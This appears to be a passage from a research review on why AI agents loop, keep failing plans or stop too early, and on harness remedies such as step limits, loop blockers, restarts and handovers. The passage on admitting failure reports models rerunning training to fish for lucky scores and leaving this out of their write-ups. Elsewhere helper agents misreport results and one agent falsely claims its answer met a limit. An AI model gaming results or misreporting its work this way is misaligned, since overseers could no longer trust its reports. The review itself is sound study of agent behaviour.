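Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each attempt at a task and makes whatever it did in the better attempts more likely. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on choosing between gambles, solving a box-pushing puzzle, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping online. On the simpler tasks, the agents' performance often improved and then collapsed. In the gambling task, their reasoning was varied at first but later repeated the same stock phrases, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap.

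One of their training methods helps to explain why variety matters. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method gives attempt *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

where *R*ᵢ is its reward. Attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the attempts follow the same template and earn the same reward, none is better than the average, so the task provides no useful signal for changing the template. Under a related method on the frozen lake, the spread of rewards dropped at training step 40, well before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Leaving out the half of the tasks with the least spread prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the lack of variety helped to cause it.

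Rewarding only the outcome also did little to preserve reasoning. On the box-pushing puzzle, agents' reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some agents wrote incoherent reasoning and still earned high rewards.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a less visible form of repetition. The variety in a model's reasoning has two parts:

*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)

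*Z* is the reasoning and *X* is everything in the context. *H*(*Z*) is the total variety in the reasoning, *I*(*X*; *Z*) is how much of that variety depends on the context, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) is how much the reasoning varies when the context stays the same. Researchers usually monitor *H*(*Z* | *X*), but it can stay high while *I*(*X*; *Z*) falls towards zero, so the model writes varied text that has little to do with its situation. Wang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether they could tell which of 64 prompts a piece of reasoning had come from. If the reasoning were a pure template, they would be right one time in 64 on average.

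An agent in this state might respond to a failed test with newly worded reasoning that would have fit any other result. This is an inference, because *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* measured how reasoning narrows over training, not how often an agent retries a failed call within a run. The main *RAGEN* experiments also used models with only half a billion parameters, except on the shopping task.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce repetition. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on the button task, the rate at which it chose the most frequent button after up to ten repeats fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias was still strong after many repeats. Adding a reward for untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

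None of these experiments tested what agents learn about stopping during training, but some of it can be inferred from the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving a task and 0 otherwise, with no deduction for the steps it takes. In the forward-looking rule, *pv* − *c* > *a*, the remaining cost (*c*) and the value of giving up (*a*) are then both zero, so the agent should continue whenever *p* is above zero. Under this reward, continuing with a 1% chance of success is better than honestly reporting that it found no fix, though a user who pays for the computing time may well prefer the report.

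But this reward reinforces persistence with the task rather than with a particular plan. A better plan has a higher *p*, and under a step limit, each step spent on a bad plan leaves fewer for a good one. So the inference explains why agents rarely give up better than why they rarely switch strategy.

Rewarding whole runs could also reinforce useless steps. In the method above, every token in a run gets the same score, so a successful run with three pointless repeats makes those repeats more likely. Failed runs make their repeats less likely, and looping runs fail more often, so training could increase or decrease repetition overall.

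### What each cause predicts

An experimenter can delete the record of past work, credit the work to someone else, or hand the task to a fresh model, which in the table means another copy of the same model that sees only the task and the current files. Chen and colleagues deleted records, and their results support the first prediction for lost records, but most of the table's other entries are inferences from how each cause would work. Crediting the work to someone else made no detectable difference in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*.

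The effects of different causes can also cancel out. If deleting a record reduces copying but makes the agent forget what it has tried, the number of repeats may hardly change.

| Cause | The record is gone | The work is called someone else's | A fresh model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost records | More repeats | No change | More repeats, unless the handover lists what failed |
| Copying from the context | Fewer repeats | No change if the rest of the text stays the same | Fewer repeats |
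| Errors that lead to more errors | Fewer errors, unless the old ones are still in the files | Little change | Fewer errors, unless the old ones are still in the files |
| Greedy choice | The same first choice again | No change | The same first choice again |
| Habits from training | No change | No change | No change, because the training is the same |
| Mistaken belief | Less persistence, unless the agent makes the same diagnosis again | Little change | Less persistence, unless it makes the same diagnosis |
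| Weight given to past spending | Less persistence | Little change, if a stranger's costs count too | Less persistence |
| Self-justification | Less persistence | Less persistence | Less persistence |

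## Observed runs: loops, retries and plans kept too long

In ordinary runs, researchers don't edit the agent's record of its past work, so it is hard to tell one cause of persistence from another. They can still count what agents do, and loops are the easiest to count because a program can find them without knowing the agent's goal.

### What counts as a loop

Chen and colleagues compare each step of a run with all the earlier ones. If *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is its result, the step has the signature

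*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

where κ puts the call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference. Step *t* is a looping action if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The results have to match character for character. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that do.

The agent that counted server clusters repeated its search twice, and both repeats were looping actions. It did useful work between the original search and the first repeat, so the steps in a loop don't have to be consecutive.

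Under this definition, the Django agent's rewrites of the validation method are not looping actions, because each differs slightly from the last and so is a new call. If the agent also runs the same test after every rewrite and gets the same error, those test runs do count as loops, even though they are sensible, since the code has changed and the agent needs to know whether the fix worked. An agent can therefore keep a wrong plan for a hundred steps with a loop rate of zero, or be counted as looping while it works properly.

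Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, describe agents that see a command, a setting or an approach fail and later try a nearly identical one. Chen and colleagues measured several kinds of such inexact repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs on CodeGym, with the full history in the context. The last column of the table divides the odds of failure in runs with each kind by the odds in runs without it, so a value above 1 means that failure was more likely in runs with that kind of repetition.

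| Kind of repetition | Runs that contain it | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result (a loop) | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, different result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Same tool, different arguments, with the same result or only a small change to the arguments | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, but a result already in the context | 52.3% | 0.69 |
| Switching from one set of arguments to another and back within three calls | 3.3% | 3.10 |

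Near-duplicate calls were more common in the runs that succeeded. This makes sense in CodeGym, where an agent often has to check one cell of a grid after another. The result probably doesn't apply to coding, where a near-duplicate is often the same failed patch again. The last row is based on few runs.

### Loops and failure

Larger models also looped. With the full history, the rate was 33.3% for Qwen3-14B, 26.0% for Qwen3-32B and 21.3% to 40.0% for three Gemini models. The rate varied more between tasks than between models. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of questions in a web-research benchmark, 55.2% of simulated household chores and 96.5% of simulated science experiments, although the rules for detecting a repeat also differed between these environments.

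Runs that loop fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six Qwen and Gemini models, all with context compression. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-8B (85% versus 68%) and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (48% versus 12%).

Hard tasks could produce both loops and failures, so a higher failure rate among looping runs does not show that loops cause a large share of failures. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Agents loop on 20% of the easy tasks and fail 10% of them, and they loop on 60% of the hard tasks and fail 70% of them. Suppose also that looping does not affect the outcome of any task. Because most looping runs are attempts at hard tasks, looping runs will then fail 55% of the time and loop-free runs 30% of the time, which is nearly the gap that Chen and colleagues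 found.

Two details of the data suggest that task difficulty explains at least part of the link between looping and failure. Repeating a call and getting a *different* result was associated with failure slightly more strongly than looping was, even though the new information should help. Qwen3-8B's looping runs were also 10.5 actions longer than its loop-free ones but contained only 6.5 looping actions on average. The agent therefore took about four more actions of other kinds, as one would expect on a harder task.

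Chen and colleagues also trained the models to avoid loops, which allows a rough test. If loops caused the whole gap, cutting Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% should have raised its success rate by about nine points, but it rose by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the expected gain was about seven points and the actual gain was 7.2. The training also made both models finish in far fewer steps, so neither result isolates the effect of loops, but together they make it unlikely that loops are equally harmful in every model.

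A better comparison would hold the task fixed. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this for a different behaviour, using a benchmark in which 22 models had each tried 108 office and software tasks three times. In 515 cases the same model succeeded at a task on some tries and failed on others. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's adherence is then

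*A* = |*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|

where *T* is the set of tools the run used and *C* is the common set. If the common set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, *A* is 3/5.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was undetectable through the first half and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. After an agent called a tool outside the common set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that failure comes from gradual drift rather than one wrong decision near the start.

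This would be important evidence against the idea that agents get locked into a bad first plan, but the measure doesn't detect most plans. The Django agent would search, edit and run tests whichever file it thought was at fault, so its adherence could be perfect throughout. Lee also calls the effect causal, arguing that only random sampling distinguishes one try from another. Random sampling explains why the tries differ, but by the last quarter of a run an agent may be trying unusual tools because something has already gone wrong.

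### Sorting failures into kinds

Other researchers read the record of each failed run and label what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known set of labels. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST covers 14 kinds of failure and more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent systems. Human experts developed the labels on about 150 of the runs and agreed closely with one another. A language model then did most of the labelling.

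The checklist in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines one of the labels, step repetition, as repeating completed steps unnecessarily and without new context. Unlike the loop definition, this requires judging whether the repetition was necessary. The label also covers one agent redoing another's work, which is weak evidence of commitment to a plan.

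*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the labels to agents that carry out investigations and reports step repetition at 15.7%, failure to notice that the task is over at 12.4% and stopping too early at 6.2%. It presents these as rates for its own runs, but they match the shares of failures that Cemri and colleagues published, so they should not count as a second confirmation. More informatively, it reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Counting only the failed runs would have made repetition look like a cause of failure.

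Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 takes eight, for instance, so it counts as a short task even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of the eight. Studies that measure length by the number of steps the agent took would count this as a long task, so they will tend to find that long tasks involve a lot of repetition.

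As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main kinds of failure. None of the seven categories covers keeping a failed plan. In one example, a shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent doesn't notice and keeps issuing commands that depend on the first. Wang and colleagues reasonably classify this as a failure to detect the state of the environment, but a researcher looking for persistence would have counted the run as persistence.

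A language model assigned most of these labels too. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 40 runs, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.84 against the human labels, while the human annotators scored 0.61 against each other. Forty runs is a small sample for seven categories, and if trained people often disagree about why a run failed, differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

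### How often agents drop a first plan

Few studies directly count how often agents abandon their first plan. A program can recognise a repeated call, but someone has to decide what the agent's plan was, when there was evidence that it was failing, and whether the agent's next step was a new plan or a variation of the old one.

*DeepRewind* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a report, comes closest to providing a count. In one experiment, a GPT-4o agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs, and 46.4% of the conclusions it accepted along the way later proved invalid. This figure measures how often the agent committed itself too early, not how long it held on to a conclusion once there was evidence against it.

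*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures commitment from a model's internal activity. It runs the same task several times and calculates how similar the activity is at a given step of each run. If the recordings have become nearly identical by step five, for example, the model has probably settled on one interpretation by then. That interpretation may well be right, so the method can detect when a model commits but not whether it has made a mistake.

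*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares coding agents on tasks of different difficulty. Agents that read the relevant code before editing and tested their changes succeeded more often, and this difference in behavior was usually visible within the first ten steps. Each agent took much the same approach to easy and hard tasks. Past effort can't explain this kind of persistence, because the agent brings the approach to each task before it has put any effort into the task. The number of steps was a poor guide to failure, because whether long runs failed more or less often depended on whether the comparison held the agent or the task difficulty constant.

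### Long single runs

Case reports can't show how often agents persist with failing plans, but they do show what an agent did after its plan failed. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model playing Pokémon Blue. At several points, the model decided it needed an item called tea to get past some guards. The item exists in later remakes but not in the original game, and the model spent many hours looking for it. The report notes that false claims about the game could get into the model's summaries and lists of goals, where they took a long time to correct.

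This looks like a mistaken belief rather than a reluctance to waste past effort, since searching for the tea would have been worthwhile if it had existed. Context compression usually makes an agent forget that something failed, but here it preserved the error. The report also found that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, which fits the experiments on copying.

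In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and decided to close it. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the model took for a crime and tried to report to the FBI. The model gave up a business it could have saved by waiting for the delivery, then kept believing the business was closed despite the continuing fees.

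A newer and much better documented case involves research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it is used to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

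The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. The paper went through ten rounds of automated review, each ending in a weak rejection. In response, the agent narrowed its claims and added caveats, but it never resumed its search for a working detector. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

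Both agents therefore gave up their most ambitious ideas too easily and then, in the same run, kept a poor substitute for days. The tests were too weak to justify dropping the early ideas. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only from 50% to 42%. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, said that concluding no signal could work because a few had failed was a "proof by example" fallacy.

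Sunk costs might explain why the agents kept the substitute, because they already had a finished draft to protect when the bad reviews came in. But the instructions also required a paper and didn't let the agents decline to write one, which gave them a good reason to keep a draft. The agents may also have had no better ideas left. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a mind already made up.

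The agents could have started again by creating helper agents with an empty context. They often created such helpers for other purposes, but rarely to take a fresh look at the question. A useful follow-up would give one helper the draft and its reviews, and another only the research question and the findings. If only the second looked for a new approach, the draft was probably keeping the agents from looking for one.

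Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and found much the same weaknesses. The difference was that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

An agent can also carry a bad approach from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, and reports little sign that they learn from experience. According to Kirgis and colleagues, even Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games in which they could keep notes on what they had learned. The notes gave them a record of past mistakes, so a lack of memory does not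 fully explain the result.

### Whether agents admit that a plan failed

An agent may know that its approach isn't working and still not tell the user. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After adjusting for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

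When the models struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the results. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

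Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's didn't mention them. Both described their methods in detail, as if they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. A reader of either write-up would have thought the plan had succeeded.

The models needed a higher score, and rerunning the same code was an easy way to get one. The reruns look like escalation because the models kept using a method that had failed, but nothing suggests that they overrated the method or were rerunning it to justify earlier work. A user would need a different remedy for this than for a mistaken belief, because the model already had enough evidence that the method had failed.

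Kirgis and colleagues found much more honesty. Their agents began with claims that would have made more attractive papers, but withdrew them when the experiments didn't support them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the project on tables, the model recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

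The tasks may explain it better. Epoch AI asked for a method that would beat a strong baseline, so a negative result meant failure. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, and a paper can report that something doesn't work. If this is right, agents will admit more readily that a plan has failed when a negative result can still complete the task. But the two studies differed in many other ways, and neither was designed to test this idea. Honest reporting also did not lead the agents to change course. The agent working on tables reported that its detectors had failed, but it still spent the rest of the week on the same negative paper.

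### Stopping or switching too soon

Models can also make the opposite error and abandon a good approach too early. This became well known through research on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that early reasoning models working on hard mathematics problems often dropped a promising line of reasoning and started another. The researchers called this underthinking. Other language models judged each line of reasoning, and by their judgments, more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line that would have led to the right answer. Encouraging these models to change course more often would therefore have made them worse.

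Agents can also stop before trying to fix the problem. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts runs on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, that end without any edit aimed at fixing the bug. These runs all fail, since every bug needs a code change. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 30B ended 27.8% of its runs this way. Without planning support in the harness, the share rose to 68.6% and the typical run lasted only five turns.

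Removing planning from the harness made a small model stop early, but it lengthened the runs of two larger models, from 74 turns to 108 for the larger Nemotron model and from 53 to 68 for one from Mistral. With or without planning, these two models almost never stopped without making an edit. Some of the small model's early stops may have been accidental, because many harnesses end a run when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

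Stronger models can stop early too. Kirgis and colleagues cite an example from PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. In the researchers' own experiments, both Opus agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its automated reviewer. Leaving budget unspent isn't always a mistake, but these agents still had the means to improve papers that fell short of their own standard.

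In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement a method that works but abandoned it after several negative experiments. The model, which came out too late for the main comparison, had probably seen this human invention in its training data. A few failures are much weaker evidence against a published method than against a guess. Suppose the model starts out 95% sure that the method is sound, and that even a sound method fails half the time because of mistakes in the code. After three failures, it should still be 70% sure, and the best next step is probably to look for a bug.

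Station is a system in which several agents do research side by side. Station's developers treat both changing direction too soon and persisting too long as common errors. A prompt quoted in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) requires the agent to review its last 50 rounds of experiments. The agent must check whether it has been changing direction after a few failures without understanding them, and whether it has been stuck in one class of methods, producing more and more analysis of an approach that can't work. It then writes its own policy for when to change direction. The prompt also warns against making small adjustments to the best existing method when many other agents have already tried similar ones without success. Such an agent may have failed only once or twice itself, so its own record would not show that the approach was exhausted.

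## Trials of remedies for agents

In the experiments with executives, the best remedies were a new decision-maker and a stopping rule set by someone else. Both are easier to apply to an agent than to a manager. A harness can enforce a rule without the agent's consent, which prevents arguments over near misses like the one at the valve company. It can also replace an agent in seconds, and the replacement has no career to protect. But unlike a new manager, who is a different person, a fresh copy of the same model may well repeat the old one's mistake.

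### Rules that the harness enforces

A step budget limits how much a failing run can waste, but it ends promising runs as readily as hopeless ones. Some evidence supports small budgets for repairs. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) cites a debugging system that made up to 20 attempts to fix each program. The last 15 attempts together improved its results by only 2.4%.

Other rules detect signs of trouble. According to *DeLoop*, the coding platform OpenHands treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. This rule would miss the agent that ran the same server search only three times and the Django agent, whose edits differed slightly.

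Chen and colleagues tested a stricter rule that blocks every repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs with loops among the executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but Qwen3-8B kept trying to repeat calls. It proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks with the rule and 69.8% without it. With the rule, it took almost as many steps as before, used slightly more tokens and solved the same share of tasks.

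Blocking can also do harm, because 29.9% of the agent's repeated calls returned something new when there was no blocker. A blocker can't identify these calls in advance, so it would stop the Django agent from rerunning its test after an edit and would return the old failure instead.

Chen and colleagues also tried three responses that take effect once a detector decides that the agent is stuck.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
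|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Remind the agent | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Have the agent criticise its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |

The loop rate is a poor measure of these responses because a run has usually looped by the time the detector fires, and it counts as a looping run whatever happens next. The other columns are more informative. Reminders and self-criticism barely shortened the runs. Ending the run saved about two steps per task and may have prevented some successes, although a difference of 3.4 points on 300 tasks could easily be chance.

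### Letting the agent decide when to stop

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, compared two ways of ending a run early. In one, the prompt allows the agent to write EXIT when it has finished or sees no prospect of progress. In the other, the harness makes a separate call to the model after every action to get a yes or no answer on whether the run should end. This check is not fully independent of the agent, because the same model answers and reads the same history.

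The tests used four Llama and Mistral models in simulated environments. Early exit saved steps but usually lowered the success rate. If it saves Δ*n* steps per task and lowers the success rate by Δ*p*, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than Δ*n*/Δ*p* steps. The last column of the table gives this threshold for some of the results.

| Model and task | Who decides | Steps saved | Success lost (points) | Pays if a success is worth less than |
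|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, household chores | Agent | 5.2 | 14.9 | 35 steps |
| Llama 70B, household chores | Separate call | 5.6 | 5.9 | 95 steps |
| Llama 70B, science experiments | Agent | 10.2 | 15.5 | 66 steps |
| Llama 70B, science experiments | Separate call | 14.0 | 6.6 | 212 steps |
| Llama 8B, moving around a grid | Agent | 1.5 | 0.0 | Any amount |
| Llama 8B, moving around a grid | Separate call | 20.5 | 25.0 | 82 steps |

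When asked in a separate call whether to stop, Llama 70B stopped more sensibly, but Llama 8B gave up far too readily. Across the twelve combinations of model and environment in the main test, the separate call preserved more successes in five, the agent's own decision preserved more in six, and the two tied in one. These results show no clear parallel to the advantage executives gained from having someone else set the rule. Lu and colleagues also wrote strict and lenient versions of each prompt and matched them to the models, so a new model might need its own wording.

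Their measure of the harm from stopping early exaggerates it. For each task, they calculate

*PD* = max(*PR*ᵣₑf − *PR*ₑₓᵢₜ, 0)

where *PR*ᵣₑf is the share of the task that the agent completed without early exit and *PR*ₑₓᵢₜ the share with it. A task on which the agent did worse adds to the harm, but one on which it did better doesn't subtract from it. Ordinary variation between runs is therefore enough to produce a positive score. When Llama 70B stopped only if both methods agreed, its average progress on household chores rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet the measure showed a loss of 5.8 points.

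### Starting again with an empty context

Adnan and Kuhn tested whether a fresh start works better than another repair. A model had six attempts in all to write a short program and fix it if it failed its tests. In the fresh-start condition, the harness at some point deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, still within the six attempts.

To decide when to restart, they fitted a curve to the contribution of each repair:

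*E*(*t*) = *E*₀*e*^(−λ*t*)

In the exponential decay model *E*(*t*) = *E*₀*e*^(−λ*t*), *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of repair *t*, *E*₀ is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness falls by half after ln 2/λ repairs and by 80% after ln 5/λ. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so these points came at 0.62 and 1.44 repairs. Rounded up, that means restarting after one repair if the threshold is a 50% decline, or after two if it is 80%.

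The curve doesn't show that failed repairs make a model worse. Suppose a third of the faulty programs have easy faults, which the model fixes on 80% of its tries, and it never fixes the others. The first repair then fixes 26.7% of the programs, the second 5.3% and the third 1.1%. This decline is exactly exponential even though the model is as good at its third repair as at its first, because fewer easy faults remain after each repair.

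The comparison with fresh starts is better evidence, because both conditions used the same problems.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% decline | Restart at 80% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

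With the later restart, all nine models in the test improved at least slightly, so a new attempt by the same model was different enough from the old one to be useful. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart, although Adnan and Kuhn write that every model improved.

The experiment had no condition with restarts at other times, so it doesn't show that the formula gives the right time to restart. It also had no condition in which the model wrote six programs independently without trying to repair any. If that approach worked as well, the formula would be unnecessary.

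The programs were also short, so a restart threw away little. A coding agent that restarts after a day's work may lose a test script, a map of the code and a list of causes it has ruled out. Tewari's model implies that repair compares better with replanning as plans grow, if the effort of making a new plan rises with the size of the whole problem and the effort of repair rises only with the size of the damaged part. The gains on short programs may therefore not carry over to large projects.

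### Handing over to a stronger model

Replacing an agent with a stronger model avoids repeating exactly the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B work on household chores until the separate check ended its run early, then gave the remaining steps to Llama 70B. Success rose by more than 10% within the same 40-step limit. Llama finished about 15 tasks that Mistral had left unfinished, although Mistral had completed roughly half of those on its own in the runs without early exit.

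Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, trained a harness to choose the moment of the handover. After each step, the harness calculates

*q*(*t*) = π × *F*(*R*(*t*))

where π is the estimated chance that the larger model can do the task, *R*(*t*) is the total of warning signs so far, such as repeated actions and stalled progress, and *F* is the estimated chance that this total is high enough to justify a handover. The larger model takes over for good when *q* reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a task on which π is 0.25 never reaches it, however badly the run is going. The rule counts past trouble as evidence and ignores past effort, as the forward-looking rule requires.

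To train handovers from a smaller model to a larger one, Lei and Huang ran both models on every training task. When only the larger model succeeded, a third model read the smaller model's run and marked when a handover would have helped. The table shows the results on 134 household tasks, with models of 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Average cost (calls to a 4-billion-parameter model) |
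|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 17 | 102 |
| Large model takes single uncertain steps | 42 | 168 |
| Large model may restart the task after four steps | 48 | 206 |
| Large model takes over when *q* is high | 61 | 165 |
| Large model alone | 68 | 231 |

Having a stronger model take over for the rest of the task worked much better than having it help with single steps, at about the same cost. After getting help with one step, a struggling agent still has to choose the next move itself.

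The handover also did better than the restart, but this doesn't show that the large model benefited from continuing the small model's work. The restart could happen only after the fourth step, while the handover could happen whenever the warning signs justified it. A fair comparison would interrupt both runs at the same point.

The large model working alone solved the most household tasks, ahead of runs that the small model started and then handed to the large one. On a data-analysis benchmark, 49 of 67 tasks were solved with a handover and 46 by the large model alone, a difference too small to mean much. Most of the benefit of handing over in these trials could come from the large model's greater ability. Testing whether a fresh start also helps would require handing some runs to a new copy of the small model.

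### Trying again with more effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested a policy that starts at the lowest setting and reruns the whole task at the highest if an outside check finds the result wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest setting, and lowered the cost by 17.4%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 76.1% to 83.0%. All eight models solved more of these tasks under this policy, but four cost more to run.

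The comparison favours the policy because the policy gets two attempts and the highest setting alone gets one. If the policy's second attempt is the same run used to score the highest setting, the policy can't do worse, because it keeps every success from that run and adds any from the first. Comparing the policy with two attempts at the highest setting would better test whether the change of effort matters.

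More effort alone is an unreliable remedy. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at the lower setting. They ran each task only once per setting, and many such reversals are probably due to chance. Higher effort also made agents check their work more, but the checks could be wrong. In one run at the highest setting, Sol reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the outside check because it broke that limit.

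The policy therefore depends on something other than the agent detecting the failure. A harness with reliable tests can use them to trigger a retry, but one that relies on the agent's report may not retry when it needs to. Letting models choose their own setting from the task description had no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

### What to tell the newcomer

Any replacement needs some account of the work so far. A full record of a dead end can keep an agent on the wrong path, as the experiment with fictional worlds showed, but an agent without a record repeats calls because it doesn't know their results. A summary falls between the two, but in *DeLoop*, summaries that listed past actions did not reliably prevent loops.

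Other ways of keeping the history did somewhat better. When the harness stored it outside the context and retrieved parts as needed, 42.7% of runs looped and the agent solved 27.7% of tasks. With the full history, 29.0% of runs looped and the agent solved 31.7% of tasks. The agent was continuing its own work, so these figures may not apply to a new agent with a different view of the problem.

Suppose the harness replaces the Django agent after its third failed edit. If the replacement reads all thirty steps, it sees the three failed attempts and many arguments for looking at the validation method. If it reads only the user's report, which names the wrong class, it will probably open the same file and may write the same edits. It might also mistake the three old edits for part of the original program.

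A better handover would undo the edits, keep the test script, and include a short note listing the three changes to the validation method that did not fix the bug and saying that nobody has checked how the form attributes reach the browser. The note should include results, because naming a call did not stop Chen and colleagues' agent from making it. It should leave out the arguments for the old plan, as at the valve company.

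Giving a restarted agent a note of findings could help as much as several restarts without one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a fresh copy looks in the wrong place 80% of the time. The chance that at least one of three independent restarts looks in the right place is then 49%. If the note cuts the error rate to 40%, a single restart has a 60% chance. None of the trials compared a full record, a note of findings and an empty context at the same point in a run. That comparison would be more useful than another test of when to restart.

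### Training against loops

Another option is to train the model to use its record differently. *DeLoop* does this with examples from the agent's own runs. Each example contains the context *x* just before a loop, the repeated call *y*⁻, and the first later action *y*⁺ in the same run that neither loops nor makes the same call. For the agent that counted server clusters, *y*⁻ is the repeated search and *y*⁺ is marking the server as visited. The method doesn't require labels for whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 examples for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

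Training then minimises

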